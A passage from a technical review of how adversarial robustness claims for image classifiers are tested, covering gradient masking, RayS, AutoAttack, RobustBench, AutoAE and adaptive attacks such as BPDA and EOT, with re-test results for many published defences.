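The RayS results showed that the three claims were inflated but understated by how much, since accuracy under AutoAttack was another 8 to 10 points lower in each case. More queries would probably not have closed the gap, because Chen and Gu allowed 40,000 queries and their accuracy curves levelled off after about 10,000 iterations. RayS more likely stopped at directions that no single flip could improve, or skipped misclassified regions along its rays.

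### Is the surrogate loss to blame?

Chen and Gu explain PGD's failure by its loss. They also ran PGD with the margin loss and two score-based attacks. SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient from class scores, raises cross-entropy. The Square attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, uses the margin. The results grouped by loss more than by access to gradients:

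| Defence | Cross-entropy: PGD, SignHunter | Margin: PGD, Square |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 60.1%, 61.9% | 57.9%, 58.2% |
| Feature Scattering | 70.4%, 67.3% | 54.8%, 55.3% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3%, 73.6% | 68.9%, 69.0% |

This pattern fits their argument that distance to the boundary is a better guide than a surrogate loss.

If the explanation is right, changing only the loss should make a gradient attack much stronger on these three defences and barely affect it on the other two. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with several losses on all five defences, so their results can test this. The table gives robust accuracy to the nearest percentage point. In the last column, the attack targets each wrong class in turn.

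| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45 | 46 | 46 | 44 |
| TRADES | 55 | 54 | 54 | 53 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 55 | 53 | 48 | 36 |
| Feature Scattering | 62 | 52 | 49 | 37 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 69 | 64 | 49 | 38 |

As predicted, the choice of loss makes a difference of about 2 points on the first two defences and 19 to 32 points on the other three. But the targeted DLR loss is also a surrogate loss, and a gradient attack using it broke more images than RayS did. The usual losses therefore caused the problem, and fixing it did not require giving up surrogate losses or gradients. Targeting one class at a time accounts for about 12 points on each of those three defences, although part of this may come from running nine targeted attacks instead of five random restarts.

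Step length also seems to matter. With the untargeted DLR loss and a fixed step of ε/4, PGD left Feature Scattering with 54.7 percent accuracy and Adversarial Interpolation with 56.8 percent. A step of 2ε lowered these to 46.6 and 46.7 percent, close to RayS's 44.5 and 46.9. Steps of 2ε take PGD from corner to corner of the perturbation budget, and RayS searches along the same corner directions. RayS's success on these two defences may therefore come as much from its long jumps as from its use of distances, though Chen and Gu ran no experiment that separates the two.

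### The anti-adversary defence

The three inflated defences changed the network's training, so they could have moved the decision boundary somewhat, but a defence by Alfarra and colleagues cannot move it. A fixed network first predicts a label for the input. The defence then takes two gradient steps that alter the input to raise the network's confidence in that label, and the network classifies the result. Alfarra and colleagues call this alteration an anti-adversary, because an attacker tries to lower the same confidence. The defence makes each prediction take about eight times as long.

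Croce and colleagues point out that making a network more confident in its own prediction does not change the prediction. The defended and undefended networks therefore have the same boundary, apart from rare numerical errors that disappear when the defence takes smaller steps. Any improvement in measured robustness must mean that the attack has become weaker.

The two-pixel classifier f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 shows how this happens. Suppose the defence moves each input by 0.1 times the gradient (2, 1), up if its label is positive and down if it is negative. This adds 0.5 to positive scores and subtracts 0.5 from negative ones, so the score at (0.5, 0.5) rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The boundary doesn't move and is still 0.1 away under ℓ∞. But as an attacker approaches it, the score falls only to 0.5 before jumping to −0.5, so the classifier looks confident right up to the boundary. DeepFool divides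 the score by the gradient's ℓ1 norm and gets 0.8/3, or about 0.27, almost three times the true distance.

On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2 percent robust accuracy for a network that they had combined with their defence. Croce and colleagues tested the same network with and without it:

| Test | With the defence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues' claim | 79.2% | |
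| RayS, 10,000 queries | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Auto-PGD on the undefended network, images reused on the defended one | 63.7% | 63.7% |

Comparing the figures across each row is more informative than the fall from 79.2 percent. The reused images gave a lower figure than RayS did, so RayS missed some adversarial examples. But RayS, which ignores confidence, did equally well with and without the defence.

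Alfarra and colleagues had tried label-only attacks themselves. They measured 86.0 percent accuracy both with and without the defence, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0 percent. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's team misused the attack or stopped it too early. An attack that almost never succeeds would give equal results for nearly any two networks, so the equal accuracies are weak evidence about the defence.

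Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, repeated the comparison on three other CIFAR-10 networks. They ran nine attacks, including RayS, and counted an image as broken if any of them succeeded. Adding the anti-adversary defence lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on two networks, from 51.01 to 51.00 percent and from 56.12 to 56.11 percent, and left the third at 52.45 percent.

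### Large logits and a discontinuous network

Attacks other than RayS can also expose a failure of PGD, and one gradient attack can succeed where another fails. In Croce and Hein's results, the same attacks ranked in nearly opposite orders on two networks.

| Attack | Atzmon and colleagues' network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 79.7% | 40.0% |
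| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 41.2% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 40.7% | 79.3% |
| Square | 48.0% | 20.4% |

Atzmon and colleagues' network has logits so large that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero, which happens in single precision once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 104. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD and six fixed-step versions of PGD on this network, each with cross-entropy and five restarts, and all seven left accuracy at exactly 78.94 percent. Step size and momentum have no effect when the gradient is zero, so the random starting points probably broke the few images that were broken.

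To confirm the cause, Croce and Hein divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran PGD again on 1,000 images. Dividing all the logits by the same number leaves every predicted label unchanged, so true robustness stays the same. If the predicted label's logit leads a wrong label's by 300, dividing by 100 cuts the lead to 3 and raises the wrong label's probability from zero to about 5 percent. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero before rescaling, and PGD's estimate of robustness was much more accurate afterward. Any tester who can see the logits can repeat this check in a few lines of code.

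FAB worked on the original network because, like DeepFool, it divides a difference between logits by the size of that difference's gradient, so any factor scaling the logits cancels. Atzmon and colleagues' own claim for this network was only about 3 points too high, at 43.17 percent compared with the 40.22 percent AutoAttack found. Their claim for an MNIST network, 97.35 percent, was 6.5 points too high.

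k-winners-take-all, the defence by Xiao and colleagues, causes a different problem. Each protected layer passes on only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the network's output jumps. Kulkarni and Weng describe its loss surface as jagged and say that the defence deliberately relies on gradient masking.

FAB uses the gradient at one point to predict where the boundary lies, and that prediction is worthless on a surface full of jumps. Auto-PGD did better, perhaps because it tries many points within the budget and needs only one of them to be misclassified. The Square attack, which uses no gradients, did best. Croce and Hein then ran it with 10,000 queries instead of 5,000 and ten restarts instead of one run, and accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0 percent, compared with the 52.4 percent Xiao and colleagues had claimed.

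### Three ways to mask the two-pixel classifier

These failures are easier to compare on one classifier whose true distances are known. The image is again (0.5, 0.5), where f = 0.3 and the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.1.

The first mask, described earlier, multiplies the score by 1,000. It stalls PGD with cross-entropy at the original image, but not PGD with the margin loss. DeepFool computes a distance of 300/3,000 = 0.1, and RayS also finds 0.1.

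Random starts make this masking harder to notice. With a budget of 0.12, about 12 percent of starting points lie close enough to the boundary for the gradient to survive rounding, so five restarts would find an adversarial example nearly half the time. PGD can therefore break some images and not others, which makes its robustness figure for a masked network believable.

The second mask turns the score into a staircase. When f is between 0 and 0.2, the classifier outputs 0.1. Between 0.2 and 0.4 it outputs 0.3, between −0.2 and 0 it outputs −0.1, and so on. The output keeps the sign of f, so the labels stay the same, but the gradient is zero on every step. PGD now stalls with any loss, and DeepFool divides by zero. RayS still finds 0.1. A score-based attack would also make progress, because the output drops from 0.3 to 0.1 on the way to the boundary. White-box attackers who know about the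 staircase can also get past it by using the gradient of f.

The third mask adds a new random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to each pixel before every prediction. This changes f by at most 0.15, so the original image always gets the right label. The noise barely affects PGD, because the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere. With a budget of 0.15, PGD ends at f = −0.15, where the noise is never large enough to restore the correct label.

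RayS and DeepFool do worse. Along the best direction, the label is random at every radius between 0.05 and 0.15, and RayS's binary search can stop anywhere in that range. If it stops at 0.08, it reports an adversarial example that the classifier labels correctly four times out of five. DeepFool's ℓ2 version, run on the classifier without noise, ends at f = −0.006, where the noise restores the correct label in about 47 percent of predictions.

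| Mask | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | DeepFool | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score times 1,000 | stalls | works | works | works |
| Staircase | stalls | stalls | fails | works |
| Random input noise | works | works | result often undone | unreliable distance |

None of the three attacks works on every mask, but each mask has at least one attack that works on it. Croce and Hein found the third problem in a real network, a randomised classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues. The classifier kept 63.1 percent accuracy under FAB, which also stops at the boundary, but only 11.7 percent under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein concluded that FAB is unsuitable for randomised defences.

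### The signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues listed the standard warning signs in 2018:

- a single-step attack breaks more images than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack breaks more images than a white-box one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses;
- a larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

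When the attacks work properly, an iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, because it could begin with the single step and keep the result. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, because the attacker could ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else. A larger budget should not lower the success rate, because it permits every change that a smaller one does.

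Croce and colleagues noticed the first sign in a 2020 paper by Shi and colleagues, where the fast gradient sign method often beat PGD. Shi and colleagues had claimed 51.0 percent robust accuracy, but an attack built for their defence reduced it to 3.7 percent. The second sign appeared when Chen and Gu ran RayS on the three inflated defences and when Croce and Hein ran Square on k-winners-take-all. The staircase classifier shows the last three signs. PGD started from the original image does not move at any budget, yet one in 64 random points within a budget of 0.12 is misclassified.

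The signs can also appear in undefended models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a paper ballot. On their three convolutional networks, standard white-box attacks failed on some images even with an unlimited budget. On one of the networks, a larger budget sometimes made Auto-PGD less successful.

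To find out why, they ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles and checked the gradient at each step. On a ResNet-20, the gradient at the first step was zero for all 1,000 images. On a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles but for none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

Mahmood and colleagues trace the zero gradients to rounding. Filled and empty bubbles are easy to tell apart, and the networks became so confident that the computer rounded their confidence to exactly 1. Adding artificial marks near the borderline between marked and blank to the training set reduced the problem for the ResNet-20, whose first gradient was then zero for only 23 of the marked bubbles and 156 of the blank ones. As far as Mahmood and colleagues know, all earlier examples of gradient masking came from defences.

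Their fix was a two-class version of the DLR loss, which amounts to the margin loss. So the problem was the same as in Atzmon and colleagues' network and in the two-pixel classifier with its score multiplied by 1,000, and it had a similar fix. Testers should therefore check for zero gradients on any network, including the undefended baseline.

### Why passing the checks proves little

Each sign comes from comparing one attack's results with another's, or with its own at a different budget. Any sign means that at least one attack has failed. If no sign appears, the attacks may all be working or all failing for the same reason.

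The three inflated defences would have passed several of these comparisons if Chen and Gu had left out the label-only attacks. On each defence, the best white-box attack was slightly stronger than the best score-based one, leaving robust accuracy at 57.9 against 58.2 percent on Sensible Adversarial Training, 54.8 against 55.3 on Feature Scattering and 68.9 against 69.0 on Adversarial Interpolation. PGD also broke more images with 100 steps than with 20, as expected. A tester could have read both results as evidence of sound gradients, even though the best white-box attacks left accuracy 18 to 32 points higher than AutoAttack did. This gap arose because PGD and Square with the margin loss had the same weakness.

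The two checks that vary the budget are weaker still. An attack that succeeds when it can change the whole image may still be weak at a budget of 8/255. For example, in the 2019 comparison of DeepFool with other attacks, the MNIST network's accuracy under PGD fell steadily as the ℓ2 budget grew, as the checklist requires, yet at a budget of 2.0 PGD still overestimated accuracy by at least 50 points.

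Random sampling is informative for two pixels, but with 3,072 pixel values, so few of the permitted changes may produce an adversarial example that no realistic number of random tries would find one. In that case, a random search would fail on both a robust network and one with masked gradients, so a tester couldn't use it to tell them apart.

Kulkarni and Weng's paper shows that even a careful evaluation can pass its own checks and still overestimate robust accuracy. Their defence runs the network twice. The first pass predicts a label, and the second keeps only the neurons that matter most for that label. They designed it so that gradients flow through both passes. To check for gradient masking, they ran the network twice without switching off any neurons. Robust accuracy was the same as for a single pass, so they concluded that the second pass did not mask gradients.

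Under AutoAttack, a version of the defence without random noise raised robust accuracy from 56.17 to 59.00 percent, even though AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square attack. But when Kulkarni and Weng took the worst result for each image over their nine attacks, accuracy was 56.12 percent, exactly the same as without the defence. They had foreseen that an image that fools the original network would also make the first pass predict the wrong label, so the second pass would keep the wrong neurons. Six of the nine attacks made adversarial images on the original network and reused them on the defended one, which AutoAttack does not do.

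The final version of Kulkarni and Weng's defence adds random noise to the input of the first pass. Its worst-case accuracy was 57.46 or 57.88 percent, depending on how they ranked the neurons, a gain of 1.3 or 1.8 points over the original network. Under AutoAttack alone, the gains were 4.1 and 3.4 points. The smaller gains may be real, but Kulkarni and Weng chose the attacks used to measure them.

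## Evidence from re-testing many defences with one fixed suite

Kulkarni and Weng chose the attacks for testing their own defence, as most researchers do. Croce and Hein had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines often tested their defences badly, and blamed the lack of a test that worked without tuning for each new defence. In 2020 they published AutoAttack, a suite that runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network instead of letting researchers choose. It counts an image as broken if any of the attacks finds an adversarial example.

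### Four attacks, no settings

| Attack | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | a higher loss within the budget | one run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | one chosen wrong class within the budget | nine runs of 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | the smallest change that reaches one chosen wrong class | nine runs of 100 iterations |
| Square | a smaller margin within the budget, using class scores only | one run of 5,000 queries |

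The first two attacks are versions of PGD. The third, FAB, builds on DeepFool and looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, doesn't use gradients, so it can test networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker. The suite doesn't include RayS or any other attack that needs only the predicted labels.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. The limit keeps FAB's computation manageable, because its untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every iteration. Croce and Hein kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted, partly because that version did best against randomised defences.

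Once one attack has broken an image, later attacks don't need to try it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard that grew out of AutoAttack, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and a network by Carmon and colleagues. The network labels 46 of the images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of them, and Auto-PGD with DLR then breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 52 percent accuracy. An ordinary PGD attack from another software library had left 58 percent.

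### How Square searches

Square, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a random search. Under ℓ∞ it works as follows:

1. Change every pixel value by +ε or −ε in a random pattern.
2. Pick a random square patch of the image and give each colour channel inside it a new change of +ε or −ε.
3. Query the class scores. If the true class now leads its strongest rival by less than before, keep the new patch. Otherwise put the old one back.
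4. Repeat, with smaller patches as the run goes on, until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

Square can attack the two-pixel classifier f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 at (0.5, 0.5) with a budget of 0.12 and one-pixel patches. If the search starts at (0.62, 0.62), f is 0.66. Lowering the second pixel to 0.38 reduces f to 0.42, so Square keeps the change. Lowering the first pixel to 0.38 as well reduces f to −0.06, which makes the label wrong.

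RayS also moves between corners of the budget. An attacker who sees only labels could not tell that the first of those changes helped, because the label is correct before and after it, so Square needs the scores to detect the improvement. On a network that reveals only its predicted label, Square would be guessing at random and the other three attacks would have no gradients to follow. All four would probably fail, but RayS would still work.

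### The re-tests of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent conference papers, 43 claiming ℓ∞ robustness and six claiming ℓ2 robustness. All but one scored below their published robust accuracy. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks, and 30 points for eight of those. One MNIST defence, by Taghanaki and colleagues, fell from 64.25 percent to zero.

The exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues, which had 52.84 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the published 52.81 percent. They had used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 iterations per image. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900 iterations of its gradient attacks, plus 5,000 queries for Square.

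Most of the published figures were only moderately wrong. Among the 46 networks in Croce and Hein's main table, the median drop was about 4 points, and 27 networks lost less than 5. A minority of defences had large drops, which changed the ranking. Several defences whose designers had claimed record robustness were much weaker than the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released years earlier.

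These results cover defence papers from about 2018 to 2020, so they do not measure the error rate of later papers, many of which report AutoAttack results themselves.

### Why one good attack was not enough

Croce and Hein counted how often each attack alone gave a result below the published figure. For each attack, they also measured the largest gap on any one network between its result and the best of the four attacks' results there.

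| Attack | Networks on which it beat the published figure | Worst gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Other attacks are still useful alongside Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, even though it looks good enough to use alone. It fell furthest behind on k-winners-take-all, where Square did better and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square was weak on most CIFAR-10 networks, but it gave lower robust accuracy than published on all nine MNIST networks.

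The worst failure was that of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on a network by Pang and colleagues. It left accuracy at 89.48 percent, while the targeted DLR attack and FAB each reduced it to zero.

The combined figure is rarely much lower than the best single result, and in the main table the difference is never more than about 2.2 points. The suite is useful mainly because a tester doesn't know in advance which attack will work on a new defence. But each attack's gap is measured against the best of the four. If all four attacks fail on a network, all four gaps are small, so the table cannot show how often the whole suite fails.

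### Randomised defences

Croce and Hein had to change the suite for networks with random outputs. Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at the same point before each step, following Athalye and colleagues' expectation over transformation technique. Square accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 queries, and it stops after 1,000 iterations to save time. They dropped FAB because the images it produces lie too close to the boundary.

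The modified suite produced a lower figure than the published one in all nine cases. The drop was more than 10 points in seven cases and more than 25 in three of those. The figure for a defence by Yang and colleagues fell from 52.8 to 26.3 percent, while the figure for one by Wang and colleagues fell only from 51.48 to 45.56 percent.

The nine cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only three papers and six of them test versions of one classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues at two budgets. For that classifier, Croce and Hein ran the ordinary attacks on the version in which randomness matters least and reused the resulting images on the other two. The results show that randomness had inflated several published claims, but not that 20 samples are enough for every randomised defence.

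### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce and colleagues accept a defence on the RobustBench leaderboard only if it meets three conditions:

- its gradients with respect to the input are in general not zero;
- the same input always gives the same output;
- classifying an image involves no optimisation loop.

They set these limits because defences outside them often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees. Several defences from earlier sections would be excluded. The staircase version of the two-pixel classifier breaks the first rule, Grathwohl's classifier breaks the second, and DiffDefense, which optimises its noise for each image, breaks the third. AutoAttack's figure for an excluded defence would be hard to trust, but exclusion doesn't show that the defence is weak.

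The rules restrict which networks qualify so that one standard test can be used. Croce and colleagues accept that testing robustness in general requires attacks adapted to each defence, but such attacks take a lot of time and nobody can standardise them. They argue that a fixed suite is mostly accurate without them for the restricted class of networks. They also invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, because they aim to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack helps by printing a warning when it detects signs that its estimate may be too high.

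An early RobustBench leaderboard, published in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, illustrates this policy. In late 2020 it listed the leading CIFAR-10 network at 65.87 percent robust accuracy at 8/255. It used this figure from the network's designers because AutoAttack's was higher, at 65.88 percent. Four of the top eight entries were marked as using the designers' figures, which differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.06 points. Careful designers could therefore match AutoAttack or slightly beat it in their own tests.

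### Who leads now

The best result on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 8 points since then, but sources disagree about which network holds it. The 2025 version of RobustBench's model list ranks a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 73.71 percent, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead names a network by Amini and colleagues, with 75.28 percent. RobustBench's list ranks that network second, with 73.10 percent.

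Amini and colleagues' method, MeanSparse, modifies a network after training by suppressing small variations in its internal features. RobustBench's list contains two pairs of networks that share an architecture and differ little in clean accuracy, so the plain network in each pair is presumably the one that they modified:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, RobustBench | Robust accuracy, Bunzel |
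|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | |
| The same architecture with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | 75.28% |
| Peng and colleagues, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | |
| The same architecture with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 68.94% | |

If 75.28 percent is right, MeanSparse raised the strongest network's accuracy by about 1.6 points. If 73.10 is right, it lowered that network's accuracy by 0.6 points and the other network's by 2.1. Neither source explains the discrepancy. Bunzel may have taken the accuracy under AutoAttack, while RobustBench shows the lowest known accuracy, which may come from a stronger attack. The lower figure is safer to use because attack results are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

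Progress at the top of this list seems to have stopped for now. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel counted at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 dates from after 2024.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, networks have improved faster. The leading entry in January 2022 had 38.14 percent robust accuracy, while the 30 networks in Bunzel's 2026 count average 46.69 percent. Mean clean accuracy is 73.12 percent across the 30 networks and 77.94 percent across the ten most robust.

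Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy networks lose when they gain such robustness. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks have about 94 percent clean accuracy, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier. On average, the CIFAR-10 entries are 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. This average is rough because Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related architecture for more than half of the entries.

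### When two AutoAttack figures differ

Two robustness figures are comparable only if they come from the same test, and the label "AutoAttack" on a results table doesn't guarantee that. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB, which it describes as much less effective than the other attacks, and used a quarter of the test images. Its figures were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same networks. Some entries on the 2020 leaderboard used a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255, which makes the test slightly easier.

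Dropping FAB does little harm on ordinary adversarially trained networks, where Croce and Hein found it a few tenths of a point weaker than targeted Auto-PGD. Dropping it is riskier on unusual networks, such as the one trained with Sensible Adversarial Training, where FAB was the strongest single attack.

The choice of software can greatly affect how well an attack performs. AttackBench, the benchmark that ranked DeepFool near the bottom, scores each implementation of an attack separately. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They wrapped each network in code that counts forward and backward passes, so the passes an attack uses to restart itself or tune its own settings count toward the same budget that the other attacks get. The code also saves the best adversarial example found during the run, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

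An attack's score on a network depends on the area between its robustness curve and the best known curve. Cinà and colleagues average the scores over all networks and rank the attacks separately for each norm.

On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9 percent in the AdvLib library and 26 percent in another library, ART. Readers of a defence paper that reports only "we ran Auto-PGD" can't tell which version it used. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found that some attacks crashed under certain conditions and others could not use a different budget for each image.

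A high rank on AttackBench is a good reason to trust an attack's implementation, but a poor guide to which attacks a suite should include. Averaging over networks favours attacks that do well on all of them. An attack that fails on eight networks but is the only one to break the ninth would rank low, although a suite needs it. AttackBench also covers only gradient-based attacks, so it cannot be used to decide whether to include Square or RayS.

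### Letting an algorithm choose the attacks

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, select attacks by what each adds to the others. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty suite. At each step it considers every candidate attack a with every allowed number of iterations t, and adds the pair with the highest value of

(Q(suite with a added) − Q(suite)) / t,

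where Q is the share of images that the suite breaks. It stops when nothing helps or when the suite would exceed 1,000 iterations in total.

In the first section's example, attack A breaks images 1 to 4, B breaks 3 to 6, and C breaks only 6 and 7. Suppose A and B take 100 iterations each and C takes 80. A and B tie for the most images broken per iteration, so suppose A is chosen first. B would then add images 5 and 6 in 100 iterations, while C would add 6 and 7 in 80. C is therefore chosen before B, even though it is the weakest attack on its own, because A already breaks two of the four images that B breaks.

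Adding an attack to a suite never breaks more new images than adding it to a smaller part of that suite would. Liu and colleagues use this property to prove that AutoAE's suite breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) as many images as the best possible suite of the same length. The guarantee covers only the candidate attacks on the list, and only the network and images used for the selection.

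Liu and colleagues let AutoAE choose from 11 candidate attacks, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one older adversarially trained network for each norm. AutoAE built a suite of four attacks for ℓ∞ and one of three for ℓ2. They then ran these suites unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench entries and measured accuracy below the lowest known figure for 29 of them. For 22 of the 29, the drop was less than 0.1 percentage points. The largest drop was 3.28 points, on an ℓ2 network by Rice, Wong and Kolter.

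AutoAE, which an algorithm assembled, found almost no adversarial examples that the hand-built AutoAttack had missed, at least on the kind of network that RobustBench accepts. This is some evidence that AutoAttack is reliable, but the two tests are not independent, because AutoAE's candidate attacks include Auto-PGD and FAB, and the others also follow gradients.

One AutoAE result is hard to believe. When AutoAE selected attacks using the leading CIFAR-10 network itself, the resulting suite reduced the network's accuracy to 46.3 percent, compared with 66.53 percent under the general suite. Both suites drew on the same candidate attacks, and the tailored one used only 664 iterations. Choosing different iteration counts for familiar attacks should not make the network misclassify another fifth of all test images. RobustBench's 2025 list still gives 66.56 percent for this network, although its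 maintainers ask for stronger results, so the 46.3 percent figure needs to be independently reproduced before anyone relies on it.

Composite Adversarial Attack, an older method by Mao and colleagues, runs attacks in a chain, each starting from the image the previous one produced. The changes add up, so the method has to clip them back to the budget. Mao and colleagues searched for a separate chain for each defence, but AutoAE's fixed suites reduced accuracy further on nine of the 13 networks where Liu and colleagues could compare the two.

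### What a known test invites

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It has worked well as a minimal test because people who want a high score no longer choose the step size, loss and restarts, and because it measures networks from different years on the same scale.

Designers can also overfit to a public test with fixed settings, even without cheating. A team that tries 20 versions of a defence and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score has selected partly for robustness and partly for whatever makes AutoAttack's four attacks fail. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and it is one reason they ask for attacks written against individual entries. The noise-free version of Kulkarni and Weng's defence may be a mild case, since its gain under AutoAttack vanished under a wider set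 of attacks.

The standard suite can fail without such selection on defences that RobustBench's entry rules exclude. If a defence's outputs are random, Square may keep a patch that only seemed to help because of a lucky draw, and Auto-PGD may follow a gradient that points elsewhere on the next query. Averaging over 20 draws reduces both problems but makes each step take about 20 times as much computation. If a defence runs its own optimisation on every image, the attacker has to follow the gradient back through every step of that optimisation, which may take too much computation or yield a gradient close to zero. AutoAttack has no setting for this, so the tester must work out how the defence computes its answer and write an attack to match.

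## Evidence from attacks designed for one defence

A tester designs an adaptive attack for one finished defence, using everything the threat model lets an attacker know about it. If the defenders change the defence, the attack has to change too. Athalye and colleagues compare this final test of the defence to measuring a model's accuracy on data kept back from training.

A fixed suite such as AutoAttack cannot adjust to a defence in this way. It can fail when a defence has random outputs, runs optimisation at test time or includes steps with no useful gradient. Many defences pass the image x through a cleaning step g before the classifier f labels it, so the prediction is f(g(x)). If g rounds the pixel values, for instance, its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

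### BPDA, EOT and transfer

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for steps without a useful gradient. A computer finds a gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes the network's output, and the backward pass works back from the output to find how each pixel affects it. With BPDA, the attacker runs the forward pass through the real defence but replaces the step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. If the cleaning step g barely changes the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged. The attacker then uses the gradient of f at the cleaned image g(x).

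Suppose a defence rounds each pixel of the two-pixel classifier f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Rounding leaves the input (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, with f = 0.3, and the true gradient there is zero because small changes round back to the same point. BPDA gives the gradient (2, 1) instead. With a budget of 0.15 and steps of 0.05, PGD moves to (0.45, 0.45) and then (0.40, 0.40), which both round back to (0.5, 0.5). The third step reaches (0.35, 0.35), which rounds to (0.25, 0.25), where f = −0.45 and the classifier gives the wrong label.

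The attacker has to keep the rounding on the forward pass. Without it, (0.38, 0.38) would look like an adversarial example, since f is −0.06 there. But the defended classifier rounds that point back to (0.5, 0.5) and labels it correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes made the attack much weaker or useless against real defences.

For random defences, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from n runs at the same point:

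∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f_r(x),

where r stands for the random numbers in each run. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of n. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is 1, and single runs scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A single run then has the right sign only 54 percent of the time. The average of 20 runs has the right sign 67 percent of the time, and the average of 200 runs 92 percent. AutoAttack's version for random defences uses 20 runs, which may be too few for a very noisy defence.

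The attacker can also transfer images made on a related model with usable gradients, often the same network without its defence. Transfer alone defeated the anti-adversary defence. But if the images don't fool the defended model, they may have been poorly suited to it, as with the DeepFool images that DiffDefense cleaned successfully.

### The case studies of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven had what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence itself made the gradients useless. They broke six of these completely and one partly:

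| Defence | What it does | Means of attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman and colleagues | encodes each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones | BPDA | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | switches off neurons at random | EOT | 0% |
| Xie and colleagues | resizes and pads the image at random | EOT | 0% |
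| Ma, Li and colleagues | detects altered images | confident errors made on the undefended network | 5% |
| Song and colleagues | replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | BPDA | 9% |
| Samangouei and colleagues | replaces the image with one from a generator network | BPDA | 55% |

The datasets and budgets differ, so the last column is not a ranking of the defences. The other two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either.

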